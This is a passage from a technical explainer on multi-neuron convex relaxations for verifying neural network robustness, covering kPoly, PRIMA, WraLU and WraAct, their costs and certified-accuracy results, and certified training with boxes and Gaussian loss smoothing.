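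kPoly uses the hulls in two places. It adds their inequalities to a linear program that narrows the intervals of later pre-activations, which in turn gives DeepPoly tighter shapes for those ReLUs. If DeepPoly still can't prove the property, kPoly tries again with a linear program that contains the grouped constraints.

Any method that bounds pre-activations can supply the correlations. Roth explains that bounding x3 + x4 is the same as adding a neuron to the layer, with weights equal to the sums of the weights of x3 and x4, and bounding its pre-activation. In the small network, this neuron has weights 2 and 0, so even box analysis finds its exact range, [−2, 2]. It misses this range only if it bounds x3 and x4 separately and adds the intervals. After an unstable ReLU layer, however, box analysis no longer captures which neurons rise and fall together, so its bounds on sums are looser there.

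### Zonotope inputs and grouped ReLUs in one system

*ERAN*, the analyser from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, supports both zonotope inputs and k-ReLU, but not together, because its option for zonotope inputs doesn't work with RefinePoly, the analysis that groups ReLUs. It comes closest to combining them for smooth vector field deformations. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) starts from a box of possible pixel values and tightens it with the smoothness limit, because the box contains images that no smooth deformation can produce. According to *ERAN*'s documentation, k-ReLU can make the certification of these deformations more precise. This combines correlated inputs with grouped ReLUs, although the set of allowed displacements is usually not a zonotope.

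If the input region is a true zonotope, kPoly could analyse the network with the affine layer e ↦ c + G·e placed in front. Back-substitution would then end at the noise symbols, so the sums kPoly computes in the first ReLU layer would match the zonotope's exactly. For the two neurons that respond identically to a change in brightness, kPoly would derive z1 − z2 ≤ 0 and z2 − z1 ≤ 0, and the joint hull would keep their outputs equal.

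## What does grouping cost, and how is the cost held down?

In the small network, the joint hull of two ReLUs has five corners, and we could compute it by hand. A real layer can have hundreds of unstable ReLUs, and the work for each group grows steeply with the group size k. kPoly, the first verifier to use k-ReLU, therefore computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three. Later methods replace the exact hull with a slightly larger shape that takes far less time to compute.

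### Where the time goes

For each group of k ReLUs, the certifier bounds weighted sums of the pre-activations to get the polytope P, splits P by the signs of the pre-activations, and computes a convex hull in 2k dimensions. It then solves a linear program for the whole network that includes the inequalities from all the hulls. The table shows how the work per group grows with k.

| k | Weighted sums to bound | Pieces, at most | Dimensions of the hull | Corners of P, at most |
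|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 3,080 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 56,882 |

The last column gives the largest number of corners that any polytope with that many faces can have in k dimensions, so it is a worst case. It matters because the hull computation starts from these corners. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PRIMA*, give the time for an exact hull of n points in d dimensions as

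n·log n + n^⌊d/2⌋,

up to a constant factor. Here d is 2k, so the exponent is k, and the number of points grows with k as well. In their experience, the exact hull of a single group of four ReLUs takes several minutes.

Bounding the weighted sums also takes computation. For one MNIST image and a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, Müller and colleagues processed about 360 groups of three. Six of the 26 bounds for each group are the neurons' own intervals, which the certifier already has. The other 20 require about 7,200 back-substitutions in total, compared with about 1,000 for DeepPoly's ordinary analysis of this network. A zonotope would need much less computation for this step, because its range formula bounds each sum directly, however deep the layer is.

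Grouping also makes the linear program larger. Three separate triangles need nine inequalities, but the exact hulls of these groups of three had 156 on average.

### How kPoly saves time

Singh and colleagues compute a single exact hull per group only for k = 2 and k = 3. For larger k, they compute the exact hull for every subset of l neurons in the group, where l < k, and intersect the results. With k = 5 and l = 3 there are ten subsets, so the certifier computes ten hulls in six dimensions instead of one in ten dimensions. It also needs only 130 different weighted sums instead of 242, because no sum involves more than three neurons.

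This loses any correlation that shows up only when more than l neurons are considered at once. For example, suppose that three ReLUs have pre-activations with |z1| + |z2| + |z3| ≤ 2, as they would if the inputs filled an L1 ball of radius 2 and each ReLU took one coordinate. At the point where all three pre-activations are 0, the true outputs are 0 as well. The relaxations allow y1 + y2 + y3 to reach the following values there:

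- 3 with separate triangles,
- 1.5 with the three pairs,
- 1 with the joint hull of all three.

The pairs remove three quarters of the error that the joint hull would remove.

kPoly also saves time by solving the final linear program with grouped constraints only if DeepPoly fails. On an MNIST network trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly alone settled 711 of the 929 correctly classified images, so fewer than a quarter needed the slower method.

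Using the hulls to narrow the intervals of individual neurons takes even more time, because it requires solving two linear programs per neuron. Singh and colleagues did this only for their four fully connected MNIST networks, which have at most 1,810 neurons. On the convolutional and residual networks, they used the grouped constraints only in the final attempt to prove the property.

They saved time on the early layers too. On the two largest convolutional networks, the first three ReLU layers got only triangles and the later ones got groups with k = 5 and l = 3. On the other convolutional networks and the residual network, only the first layer was limited to triangles, and k was chosen so that the total number of three-neuron hulls stayed at or below 500. If n neurons are divided into blocks of size k, the number of such hulls is

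n·(k − 1)·(k − 2)/6.

A budget of 500 therefore covers 250 neurons with k = 5, but only 41 with k = 10.

### Which neurons belong together?

For a layer with 100 unstable ReLUs there are 161,700 possible groups of three, so the certifier has to choose which to use. kPoly sorts the neurons by the area of their triangle relaxations and groups those with the largest areas together. The area shows how much precision a triangle can lose. But grouping recovers this loss only if the pre-activations are correlated, and sorting by area doesn't account for correlation.

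Singh and colleagues compared sorting by area with random grouping on the first 100 images for a small convolutional MNIST network. Sorting by area certified 35 images, random grouping 34, and triangles alone 20, so most of the gain came from grouping itself. They report that the random groups also gave worse bounds, but a difference of one image is too small to say much about the sorting rule.

kPoly's blocks don't overlap, which is a more serious restriction. If neurons 1 to 3 are in one block and neurons 4 to 6 in another, kPoly never uses the correlation between neurons 3 and 4. PRIMA, the verifier that Müller and colleagues built as kPoly's successor, uses many small groups that overlap. Three parameters control them:

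- the partition size n_s: PRIMA first sorts the neurons as kPoly does and divides them into sets of this size,
- the group size k, usually 3,
- the overlap s: within a set, any two groups may have at most s neurons in common.

The usual setting is n_s = 100, k = 3 and s = 1. With s = 1, each pair of neurons can appear in at most one group. A set of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and each group of three neurons uses three of them, so there are at most 1,650 groups. If groups could not share any neurons, there would be at most 33.

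Müller and colleagues tried several settings on the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, using the first 100 MNIST images and no other refinement.

| Group size k | Partition size n_s | Overlap s | Images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (triangles) | – | – | 21 | 2.6 s |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 26 | 5.8 s |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 6.5 s |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 28 | 67.8 s |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 54.1 s |
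| 3 | 100 | 1 | 28 | 16.6 s |

The first few groups help the most. Increasing the partition size from 10 to 20 verified two more images and added less than a second of running time. Larger sizes verified no more images, even at ten times the running time. The bounds in the last three rows may still be better, because the count leaves out improvements too small to complete a proof.

A second experiment measured the bounds themselves on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Keeping a random tenth of PRIMA's groups retained 37% of the improvement over the triangle relaxation. Replacing all the groups with the same number of random ones lost about 10% of the improvement, and recovering it took about twice as many random groups. Müller and colleagues attribute this to random groups sometimes overlapping heavily and leaving other neurons out. The exact choice of groups thus seems to matter less than having enough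 of them, spread evenly over the layer.

### What ERAN calls k

ERAN has an option called "sparse_n", which ETH Zurich's documentation describes as the size of k for the k-ReLU framework, with a default of 70. Taken literally, this would mean groups of 70 ReLUs, with about 10^21 pieces each.

The same documentation has a table of PRIMA results that lists N, which is 50 or 100, and K, which is always 3. For each network, N matches the partition size that Müller and colleagues report. So "sparse_n" is almost certainly the partition size n_s, and the group size is 3.

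The description is probably left over from kPoly, where k was the size of the block and l the size of the subsets for which it computed hulls. In PRIMA's notation these are n_s and k. Therefore "k = 5" in Singh and colleagues' experiments and "k = 3" in Müller and colleagues' both involve hulls of three neurons.

### Adding one output at a time

PRIMA also computes each hull differently from kPoly. Both cut P into pieces by sign, but PRIMA's Split-Bound-Lift Method then adds the outputs one at a time and joins pieces after each addition.

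On the small network, the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2 has four pieces. Consider the two with x3 ≤ 0. The method first adds only x6, which equals x4 on one piece and 0 on the other. The hull of these two pieces is a tetrahedron in three dimensions, with the inequalities

x3 ≤ 0, x6 ≥ 0, x6 ≥ x4, 2·x6 ≤ 2 + x3 + x4.

The two pieces with x3 ≥ 0 give a similar tetrahedron, with 2·x6 ≤ 2 − x3 + x4. Then the method adds x5, which is 0 on the first tetrahedron and x3 on the second, and joins them in four dimensions. The result contains the inequality that proved x7 ≤ 4,

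2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

For a group of three, the method joins four pairs of shapes in four dimensions, two pairs in five and one pair in six. This means computing more hulls, but most are in fewer dimensions, and each involves only two shapes.

With exact hulls, this only reduced the average time per image on the five-layer network from 133 to 107 seconds. Most of PRIMA's speed comes from also approximating the hulls.

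### Finding inequalities by blending

An inequality holds on the convex hull of two polytopes exactly when it holds on both polytopes, so to describe the hull we need the tightest inequalities that are valid for both. The usual exact algorithm adds the corners of the second polytope one at a time and recomputes the full list of tight inequalities after each one. That list can grow quadratically at every step.

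PRIMA's Partial Double Description Method adds all the corners at once. It starts with an inequality that holds on both polytopes and mixes in more and more of one that holds only on the first. It stops when the mixture touches a corner of the second polytope, since going further would cut that corner off, and keeps the resulting inequality. It does this for many pairs of inequalities, repeats the process with the two polytopes swapped, and combines the results.

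We can find the small network's inequality by the same kind of blending. On both tetrahedra, 2 + x3 + x4 − 2·x6 ≥ 0. On the first one alone, −x5 ≥ 0. Adding t times the second inequality to the first gives

2 + x3 + x4 − 2·x6 − t·x5 ≥ 0.

As t grows from 0, the inequality gets tighter on the second tetrahedron. At the corner with x3 = x5 = 2 and x4 = x6 = 0, the left-hand side is 4 − 2t, which reaches 0 at t = 2 and gives the inequality we wanted.

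Every inequality this method finds is valid, so the resulting shape is sound. The method can miss some inequalities, which makes the shape larger than the hull. Müller and colleagues prove that it misses none in up to three dimensions. They also discard any inequality if another one touches all the corners it touches. This keeps the list short, but may lose some precision if the list was already incomplete.

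For polytopes with at most n_v corners and n_a inequalities, the worst-case time is proportional to

n_v·n_a^4 + n_a^2·log(n_a^2).

(This is quadratic in the number of inequalities according to the paper's overview, but the bound in its theorem is the fourth power.) The dimension no longer appears as an exponent. The whole method still takes time exponential in k, because each group starts with 3^k − 1 weighted sums and up to 2^k pieces.

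### A slightly larger shape with fewer inequalities

Müller and colleagues compared the approximate hulls with the exact ones on the roughly 360 groups of three from the MNIST image mentioned above. On average, the approximate hulls had about 5% more volume than the exact ones, while separate triangles had four times the volume. The approximate hulls were about 200 times as fast to compute as the exact ones.

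Each group also had 44 inequalities on average instead of 156. For 360 groups, this reduced the total from about 56,000 to 16,000, and the final linear program ran eight times as fast. The average total time per image fell from 133 seconds to 15.5, with the same 28 images verified.

When the hulls were also used to narrow the neurons' intervals, the approximate version took 100 seconds and verified 55 images, while the exact one took 313 seconds and verified 52. The approximate version verified more despite its looser shape because the solver works under a time limit. With fewer inequalities, the solver finishes more of the linear programs, which gives tighter intervals.

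A group of four now takes less than 50 milliseconds. Even so, Müller and colleagues found it best to use the time saved for more groups of three.

### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

The cutting step relies on the ReLU being linear on each piece. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so PRIMA splits the neuron's interval at a point c and bounds the curve on each side between two straight lines. It chooses c to minimize the total area between the lines.

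On each piece, the output now lies between two lines instead of on one, so each added output doubles the number of corners. For a group of three, computing the exact hull directly can take minutes, while PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. Even an exact hull only approximates the real function here, because the region between the two lines already includes points that the curve never reaches.

Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, is easier. PRIMA cuts P into regions according to which input is the largest. In each region the output equals that input, so the pieces are exact, as they are for a ReLU.

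### WraLU: tilting the faces of P

Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, avoid cutting P into pieces. Their method, WraLU, starts from the lower faces of the hull, which are always y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each neuron, and makes each upper face by tilting one of the inequalities that define P.

The diamond's inequality 2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 0 shows how. WraLU looks for the largest β such that

2 + x3 + x4 ≥ β·x5

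at every corner of the diamond. Only the corner (2, 0) has a non-zero x5. There the left-hand side is 4 and x5 is 2, so β = 2. The next step is to find the largest β such that

2 + x3 + x4 − 2·x5 ≥ β·x6.

Only the corner (0, 2) has a non-zero x6, and again β = 4/2 = 2. These two divisions give 2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 2·x5 + 2·x6, the inequality used to prove x7 ≤ 4. If β is 0, WraLU tries β·(x5 − x3) instead of β·x5, and likewise for x6. The diamond's other three inequalities lead to the same result, so WraLU finds the exact hull in this example.

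Checking the corners of P is enough, even though the sign boundaries run through its interior. A ReLU is convex, so subtracting a positive multiple of it from a linear function gives a concave function, and a concave function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner.

Once WraLU has the corners of P, it takes time proportional to k²·n_a·n_v. In general, it doesn't find the tightest possible faces, because it fixes the β for one output before it handles the next.

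The number of inequalities is also easy to predict, because each inequality of P gives one upper face and each neuron gives two lower faces. A group of three therefore has at most 26 + 6 = 32 inequalities, 27% fewer than PRIMA's average of 44. Ma and colleagues report savings of up to 30%.

On random polytopes in two to four dimensions, WraLU was up to 30 times as fast as PRIMA's hull algorithm, and the WraLU paper's precision measure for its shapes was 0.4 to 0.7 times that for PRIMA's. If this measure is volume, WraLU can't gain as much on the groups Müller and colleagues examined, because PRIMA's shapes there were on average only about 5% larger than the exact hulls. The random polytopes were probably harder for PRIMA than those that come up in verification.

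Results on real networks fit this reading. When Ma and colleagues replaced PRIMA's hull algorithm with WraLU, PRIMA verified about as many images in up to 50% less time. The saving came both from computing the hulls, which took half as long, and from solving the smaller linear programs, which took as little as half the time. The smaller linear programs probably matter more on larger networks. Müller and colleagues found that computing the hulls took only 7% of PRIMA's running time on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, so a faster hull algorithm would save little there unless it also produced fewer inequalities.

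### Other functions and larger groups

In *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) extend the approach to sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling and other functions. They explain that their method, WraAct, simplifies a general activation function using functions with two linear pieces, and then only has to enclose those. According to the project page, WraAct verifies up to 20 more samples than PRIMA on a benchmark of 100.

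*Support Triangle Machine (2025)* lifts a single-neuron approximation to several neurons, to gain precision without the complexity of designing a multi-neuron approximation from scratch.

Larger groups are now possible but less clearly useful. WraLU and WraAct can both handle eight dimensions within ten seconds, although the WraAct project page puts WraLU's efficient range at about four. At ten seconds per group, 360 groups would take an hour. The first step would also grow, since a group of eight has 6,560 weighted sums to bound.

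Computing the hull for a small group is now fast. Ma's software library, also called wraact, covers seven types of activation function. By his own measurements, it computes each hull in 0.20 to 1.66 milliseconds in what he calls practical dimensions. At the slower rate, 360 groups would take about 0.6 seconds, so the weighted sums and the linear programs would take most of the time.

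## How many more inputs are certified, and in how much time?

Singh and colleagues ran the main test of k-ReLU for kPoly in 2019. They used nine networks, six for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For each network, they removed the misclassified images and tried to prove the rest robust in an L∞ ball with three certifiers: DeepPoly, kPoly and RefineZono, which refines DeepZ with LP and MILP solvers. Müller and colleagues later ran PRIMA on the same networks and radii.

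The table shows how many images each certifier proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The PRIMA results and the attack-based upper bounds are from ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*.

| Network | ε | Correct | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
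| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) | 598 (42 s) | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) | 775 (15 s) | 804 |
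| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) | 249 (64 s) | 253 |

(Despite its name, the 6×100 network has five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. It is the five-layer network of the previous section.)

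Each row covers 1,000 images, so dividing a count by ten gives the certified accuracy in percent. On the 6×100 network, certified accuracy rises from 16.0% with DeepPoly to 44.1% with kPoly and 51.0% with PRIMA. On the ResNet, it rises from 24.3% with DeepPoly to 24.5% with kPoly and 24.9% with PRIMA.

On the 6×100 network, DeepPoly takes about five minutes to process all 960 images, kPoly about 82 hours and PRIMA about 42 hours. That is 17 minutes for each image that kPoly certifies and DeepPoly doesn't, and 7 minutes for each image that PRIMA certifies and DeepPoly doesn't. On the ResNet, kPoly took more than six extra hours to certify two more images.

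kPoly certified more images than RefineZono on every network. Singh and colleagues also write that it was faster on every network, but their own table has one exception, the ResNet, where RefineZono took 27 seconds and kPoly 91. On three of the networks RefineZono certified fewer images than plain DeepPoly, probably because it starts from DeepZ's bounds and its solvers run under time limits.

### How much of the gap closes?

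Two more certified images are a much smaller share of 700 undecided images than of ten. The next table therefore shows what share of the gap between DeepPoly's certified accuracy and the upper bound kPoly and PRIMA closed.

| Network | Training | Gap, in points | Closed by kPoly | Closed by PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | ordinary | 68.2 | 41% | 51% |
| MNIST 9×100 | ordinary | 63.8 | 29% | 39% |
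| MNIST 6×200 | ordinary | 60.9 | 46% | 65% |
| MNIST 9×200 | ordinary | 65.2 | 38% | 56% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 58.8 | 32% | 75% |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 9.3 | 27% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | on adversarial examples | 12.3 | 33% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | on adversarial examples | 19.2 | 20% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | on certified bounds | 1.0 | 20% | 60% |

On the ordinary networks, kPoly closed between 29% and 46% of the gap. It closed a smaller share on the deeper network of each pair, even though errors build up with depth and should leave more for grouping to recover.

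These shares are probably too low, since the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, which would make the upper bounds too high. The shares depend a good deal on the bound. For the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, ETH Zurich gives a bound of 613 images, which puts PRIMA's share at 32%. The PRIMA paper reports 482 certified images and a bound of 550, which would raise the share to 47%. For MNIST ConvSmall, the paper reports 640 certified images and a bound of 733, so PRIMA closes 84% of the gap.

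The two sources contradict each other on the ResNet. The paper reports 248 certified images and an upper bound of 248, so every image is decided, but ETH Zurich's table lists 249 certified images, one more than that bound allows. The table also lists 289 correctly classified images instead of 290, so the two runs may have used slightly different versions of the network or the image preprocessing.

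### What grouping contributes by itself

kPoly and PRIMA do more than group ReLUs, so the tables can't tell us how much of the gain is due to grouping. The cleanest comparison in the kPoly paper is the 100-image test on MNIST ConvSmall described earlier, where k-ReLU certified 35 images and triangles 20. On this network kPoly used no MILP and didn't narrow any intervals, so the 15 additional images come from the joint hulls. Triangles took 9 seconds per image. Singh and colleagues give no time for k-ReLU on these 100 images, but on the full set it averaged 477 seconds, about 50 times as long.

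Müller and colleagues' parameter study on the 6×100 network shows the separate effect of each technique more clearly. At most 90 of the 100 images in the study can be robust. The table compares triangle relaxations with relaxations over groups of three neurons, with and without other refinements. "Narrowing" means a solver recomputes the interval of each pre-activation.

| Other refinements | Triangles | Groups of three |
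|---|---|---|
| none | 21 (2.6 s) | 28 (17 s) |
| MILP for 30 neurons of the last layer | 23 (4.6 s) | 30 (42 s) |
| narrowing with LP | 27 (24 s) | 45 (99 s) |
| narrowing with LP, and MILP in the second layer | not tested | 54 (115 s) |
| the same, and MILP for up to 100 neurons in the last two layers | not tested | 60 (189 s) |

Grouping alone certifies 7 more images and narrowing alone certifies 6 more, in similar times. Together they certify 24 more. This makes sense because the joint hulls give tighter intervals in the next layer, which make the triangles and hulls there smaller. Someone with 20 seconds per image could use either method, but someone with 100 seconds could use both and certify far more images than triangles did in this test.

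The 510 certified images in the main table come from a setting like the fourth row's, with LP and MILP narrowing. That row has no triangle result, so we can't say how many of the 510 need grouping.

Singh and colleagues measured output volumes on the 9×200 network. These isolate the effect of k more directly, though they aren't counts of proofs. They correspond to an average interval width of about 29 with triangles, 5.9 with pairs and 3.5 with groups of three, so going from pairs to groups of three makes the intervals only 1.7 times narrower.

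If each of the network's eight ReLU layers contributed equally, the improvement over triangles would be about 22% per layer with pairs and 30% with groups of three. Even intervals of width 3.5 may be too wide for a proof, depending on how far apart the scores are. The volume also doesn't measure how the scores vary together, which a robustness proof depends on.

### Differences between the columns

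Several things change from one column of the main table to the next, or from one row to the next, besides the use of joint hulls:

- *Exact encodings.* On the four fully connected networks, kPoly used MILP to narrow the intervals in the second ReLU layer. PRIMA did the same, and on most of the convolutional networks it also used MILP for some neurons in the last one or two layers, from 30 neurons on MNIST ConvSmall to 512 on CIFAR-10 ConvBig.
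- *Group size.* Among the fully connected networks, kPoly used groups of three only on 6×100 and pairs on the other three, while PRIMA used groups of three on all of them.
- *Hardware.* kPoly ran on processors with 10 or 14 cores. PRIMA ran on 20 cores for the fully connected networks, and on 16 cores with a graphics card for the convolutional ones.
- *Time limits.* The solvers stop after a fixed time, so a faster processor can certify more images. ETH Zurich warns that results will vary for this reason.

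The second item explains why kPoly was faster on the 9×100 network, where it used pairs, than on the smaller 6×100, where it used groups of three. The same item may also explain part of PRIMA's advantage on the three networks where kPoly used only pairs.

Singh and colleagues also chose challenging radii. DeepPoly proves nearly everything if ε is very small, and few images are robust if it is very large. The largest gains appear in between, so the table is weak evidence of how much grouping would help at a radius chosen for an application.

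The method from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes one ReLU at a time and computes no hulls of groups, so it is a useful check on the value of grouping. Müller and colleagues quote its published results for seven of the nine networks. It certified 429 images on the 6×100 network, 12 fewer than kPoly, but on 9×100, 6×200 and 9×200 it certified 15, 27 and 22 more. On MNIST ConvSmall it certified 436 images in 55 seconds each, while kPoly certified 347 in 477 seconds each. PRIMA beat it on all seven networks. In 2020, kPoly's form of grouping was not clearly the best way to improve on the triangle relaxation, and PRIMA's many overlapping groups put it ahead.

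### What the reviewers wanted to know

The reviewers of the kPoly paper by Singh and colleagues asked mostly about running time. One pointed out that the submission gave only the time limits of the LP and MILP solvers, which are subroutines, and asked for the total time and how it grows with network size. This reviewer suspected that solving a linear program for every neuron would make the method ineffective on large networks, and asked for results on CIFAR-10 and on a network with 107,496 hidden units.

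The published paper includes all of these except a proper study of scaling. Its running times don't grow steadily with network size: kPoly took 477 seconds per image on ConvSmall, which has 3,604 neurons, and 91 seconds on the ResNet, which has 107,496. These times don't refute the reviewer's objection, because on the ResNet kPoly used the solver only for a final attempt, and only on the 47 images DeepPoly had not certified.

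Another reviewer asked for comparisons with a purely LP-based and a purely MILP-based method, because kPoly mixes the two. The 100-image test with triangles partly provides the LP comparison. The paper has no MILP-only baseline, so it doesn't show how close kPoly comes to exact verification in the same time.

This reviewer also questioned the choice of networks. People usually certify networks that are already fairly robust, and the submission's certified accuracies, 45% for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 23% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, were far below those other work had reached with better training. In response, Singh and colleagues tried one more standard network on 100 images. The reviewer considered that too few to conclude anything and asked for at least 1,000, which the published paper has.

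### Other activations, and a steering network

PRIMA's gains on sigmoid and tanh networks are about as large as on ReLU networks. Müller and colleagues tested eight ordinary MNIST networks on 100 images each and chose each ε so that DeepPoly would certify fewer than half. PRIMA certified 14 to 34 more images than DeepPoly on each network. For example, on a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, the number of certified images rose from 18 to 52, and the time per image rose from 0.4 to 186 seconds. They don't give upper bounds for these networks, so we can't tell how much of the gap remains.

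They also analysed a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Here a certifier bounds how wrong the angle can get. The table shows the average of the largest errors that an attack found and that each certifier could not rule out. (GPUPoly is DeepPoly on a graphics card.)

| ε | Found by attack | GPUPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 9.41° | 10.35° (1.6 s) | 10.17° (154 s) |
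| 2/255 | 11.46° | 18.35° (2.4 s) | 17.05° (240 s) |

PRIMA closes about 19% of the gap at both radii but takes about 100 times as much computing time. The improvement hardly matters at the smaller radius because the network's average error on unchanged images is already 7.37°.

### Why robust training leaves less to gain

The five ordinary networks have gaps of 59 to 68 points, and the four robustly trained ones have gaps of 1 to 19. PRIMA closes a similar share of the gap in both groups, but where the gap is small, that share is only a few images.

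The gap is small because certified training minimises the bounds that a certifier computes. DeepPoly and the joint hulls lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, so training can tighten the bounds by making ReLUs stable. This seems to have happened in the experiments for *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), where many ReLUs switched between stable and unstable early in training and then settled down. A joint hull can only recover precision that the separate triangles lose, and they lose little on such a network.

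Training on adversarial examples doesn't involve a certifier, so it has less of this effect. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way have gaps of 12 and 19 points.

The ResNet is an extreme case. It classifies only 29% of the images correctly, and Müller and colleagues describe it as so heavily regularised that even exact verification with MILP is feasible, which makes a relaxation unnecessary. They argue that ordinary networks are more relevant because robust training gives up accuracy to make certification easier. The reviewer instead thought a certifier should be judged on networks with high certified accuracy. A tighter certifier is the only option for a user who cannot retrain the network, but where retraining is possible, it has so far gained much more than grouping.

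### Training with boxes

In certified training, the certifier is part of the loss function and bounds the network's scores over the whole L∞ ball around each training image. The loss uses the lower bound for the right label's score and the upper bound for every other label's score, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Any of the relaxations described so far could supply these bounds. DiffAI, which produced the MNIST ConvBig network above, introduced training with boxes and with hybrid zonotopes.

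Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each with the relaxation used in training. The second column measures tightness on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. The others show certified accuracy.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, fully connected, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
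|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

The hybrid zonotopes here keep affine layers exact but put an interval around the output of each unstable ReLU. CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the intermediate intervals and DeepPoly for the output. Across the paper's four datasets, boxes did worse than another method only once, by 0.7 points against CROWN-IBP on a Fashion-MNIST network.

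Hybrid zonotopes are strictly tighter than boxes, so for any fixed weights they certify every input that boxes certify. Jovanović and colleagues point out that, with perfect optimisation, training with hybrid zonotopes could therefore never give worse results than training with boxes. In practice, training follows the gradient of the loss, and with tighter relaxations it gets stuck at worse weights.

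An example from Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, shows how this can happen. Let y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is the weight to train. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1. The relaxations give these lower bounds:

- boxes: 1,
- DeepPoly: 1 if w ≤ 0, and w if w > 0,
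- DeepZ: (1 + w²)/2.

DeepPoly's bound jumps from 1 down to 0 as w passes 0, because DeepPoly switches the lower line of its ReLU relaxation there from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ x. At w = 0.1, the gradient is small and positive, which does not indicate that the bound is much better just to the left. Hybrid zonotopes have similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable.

DeepZ's bound is continuous. Its slope λ = u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the rule for unstable ReLUs meets the rules for stable ones without a jump. But λ depends on the weights, so the bound is a curved function of them. Jovanović and colleagues call this sensitivity and measure it by how the output bounds change when the first layer's weights move by δ. With boxes, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With DeepZ, they are ratios of polynomials in δ, whose degree can reach 6M² in a network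 with two ReLU layers of M neurons, or 60,000 for M = 100. Each further ReLU layer can multiply this worst-case degree by 3M. A loss built from such bounds can have many poor local optima.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, for example by preventing DeepPoly's lower line from switching. Each repair tended to damage another property, and none of the repaired versions gave better training results than boxes.

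### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues smoothed the loss without changing the relaxations. They minimise the average loss over small random changes to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution, rather than the loss at the current weights. They prove that this average has no jumps and that local optima become shallower. They can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it in two ways. The first evaluates the loss at many pairs of randomly changed weights and needs no gradient. The second averages the gradients at two changed versions of the weights and is up to 40 times as fast as the first.

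The same complete verifier certified all the networks, so a loose relaxation in training no longer meant a loose one in certification. With the usual gradients, boxes still did best in all four settings. With the first smoothing method, DeepPoly beat boxes in all four. But smoothed DeepPoly beat boxes trained with the usual gradients only at the small radii, by 0.3 points on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 1.3 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At the large radii it was about 3 points worse on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10.

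The second method is fast enough for larger networks. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the certified accuracies were:

| Network | Boxes | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5, 281,000 weights | 45.4% | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| CNN5-L, 1.25 million weights | not tested | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| CNN7, 17.2 million weights | 56.0% | 63.2% | too slow |

MTL-IBP mixes the box loss with the loss on adversarial examples. On the same network, smoothed DeepPoly scores one to three points higher. But MTL-IBP can train CNN7, which is 14 times the size of CNN5-L, and the larger network adds more points than the tighter relaxation does. MTL-IBP therefore gets better results as long as DeepPoly is too slow for CNN7.

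Balauca and colleagues say the first method could in principle also train networks using multi-neuron constraints on grouped ReLUs, since it needs no gradient, but the computation required would limit it to small networks. They didn't try it.

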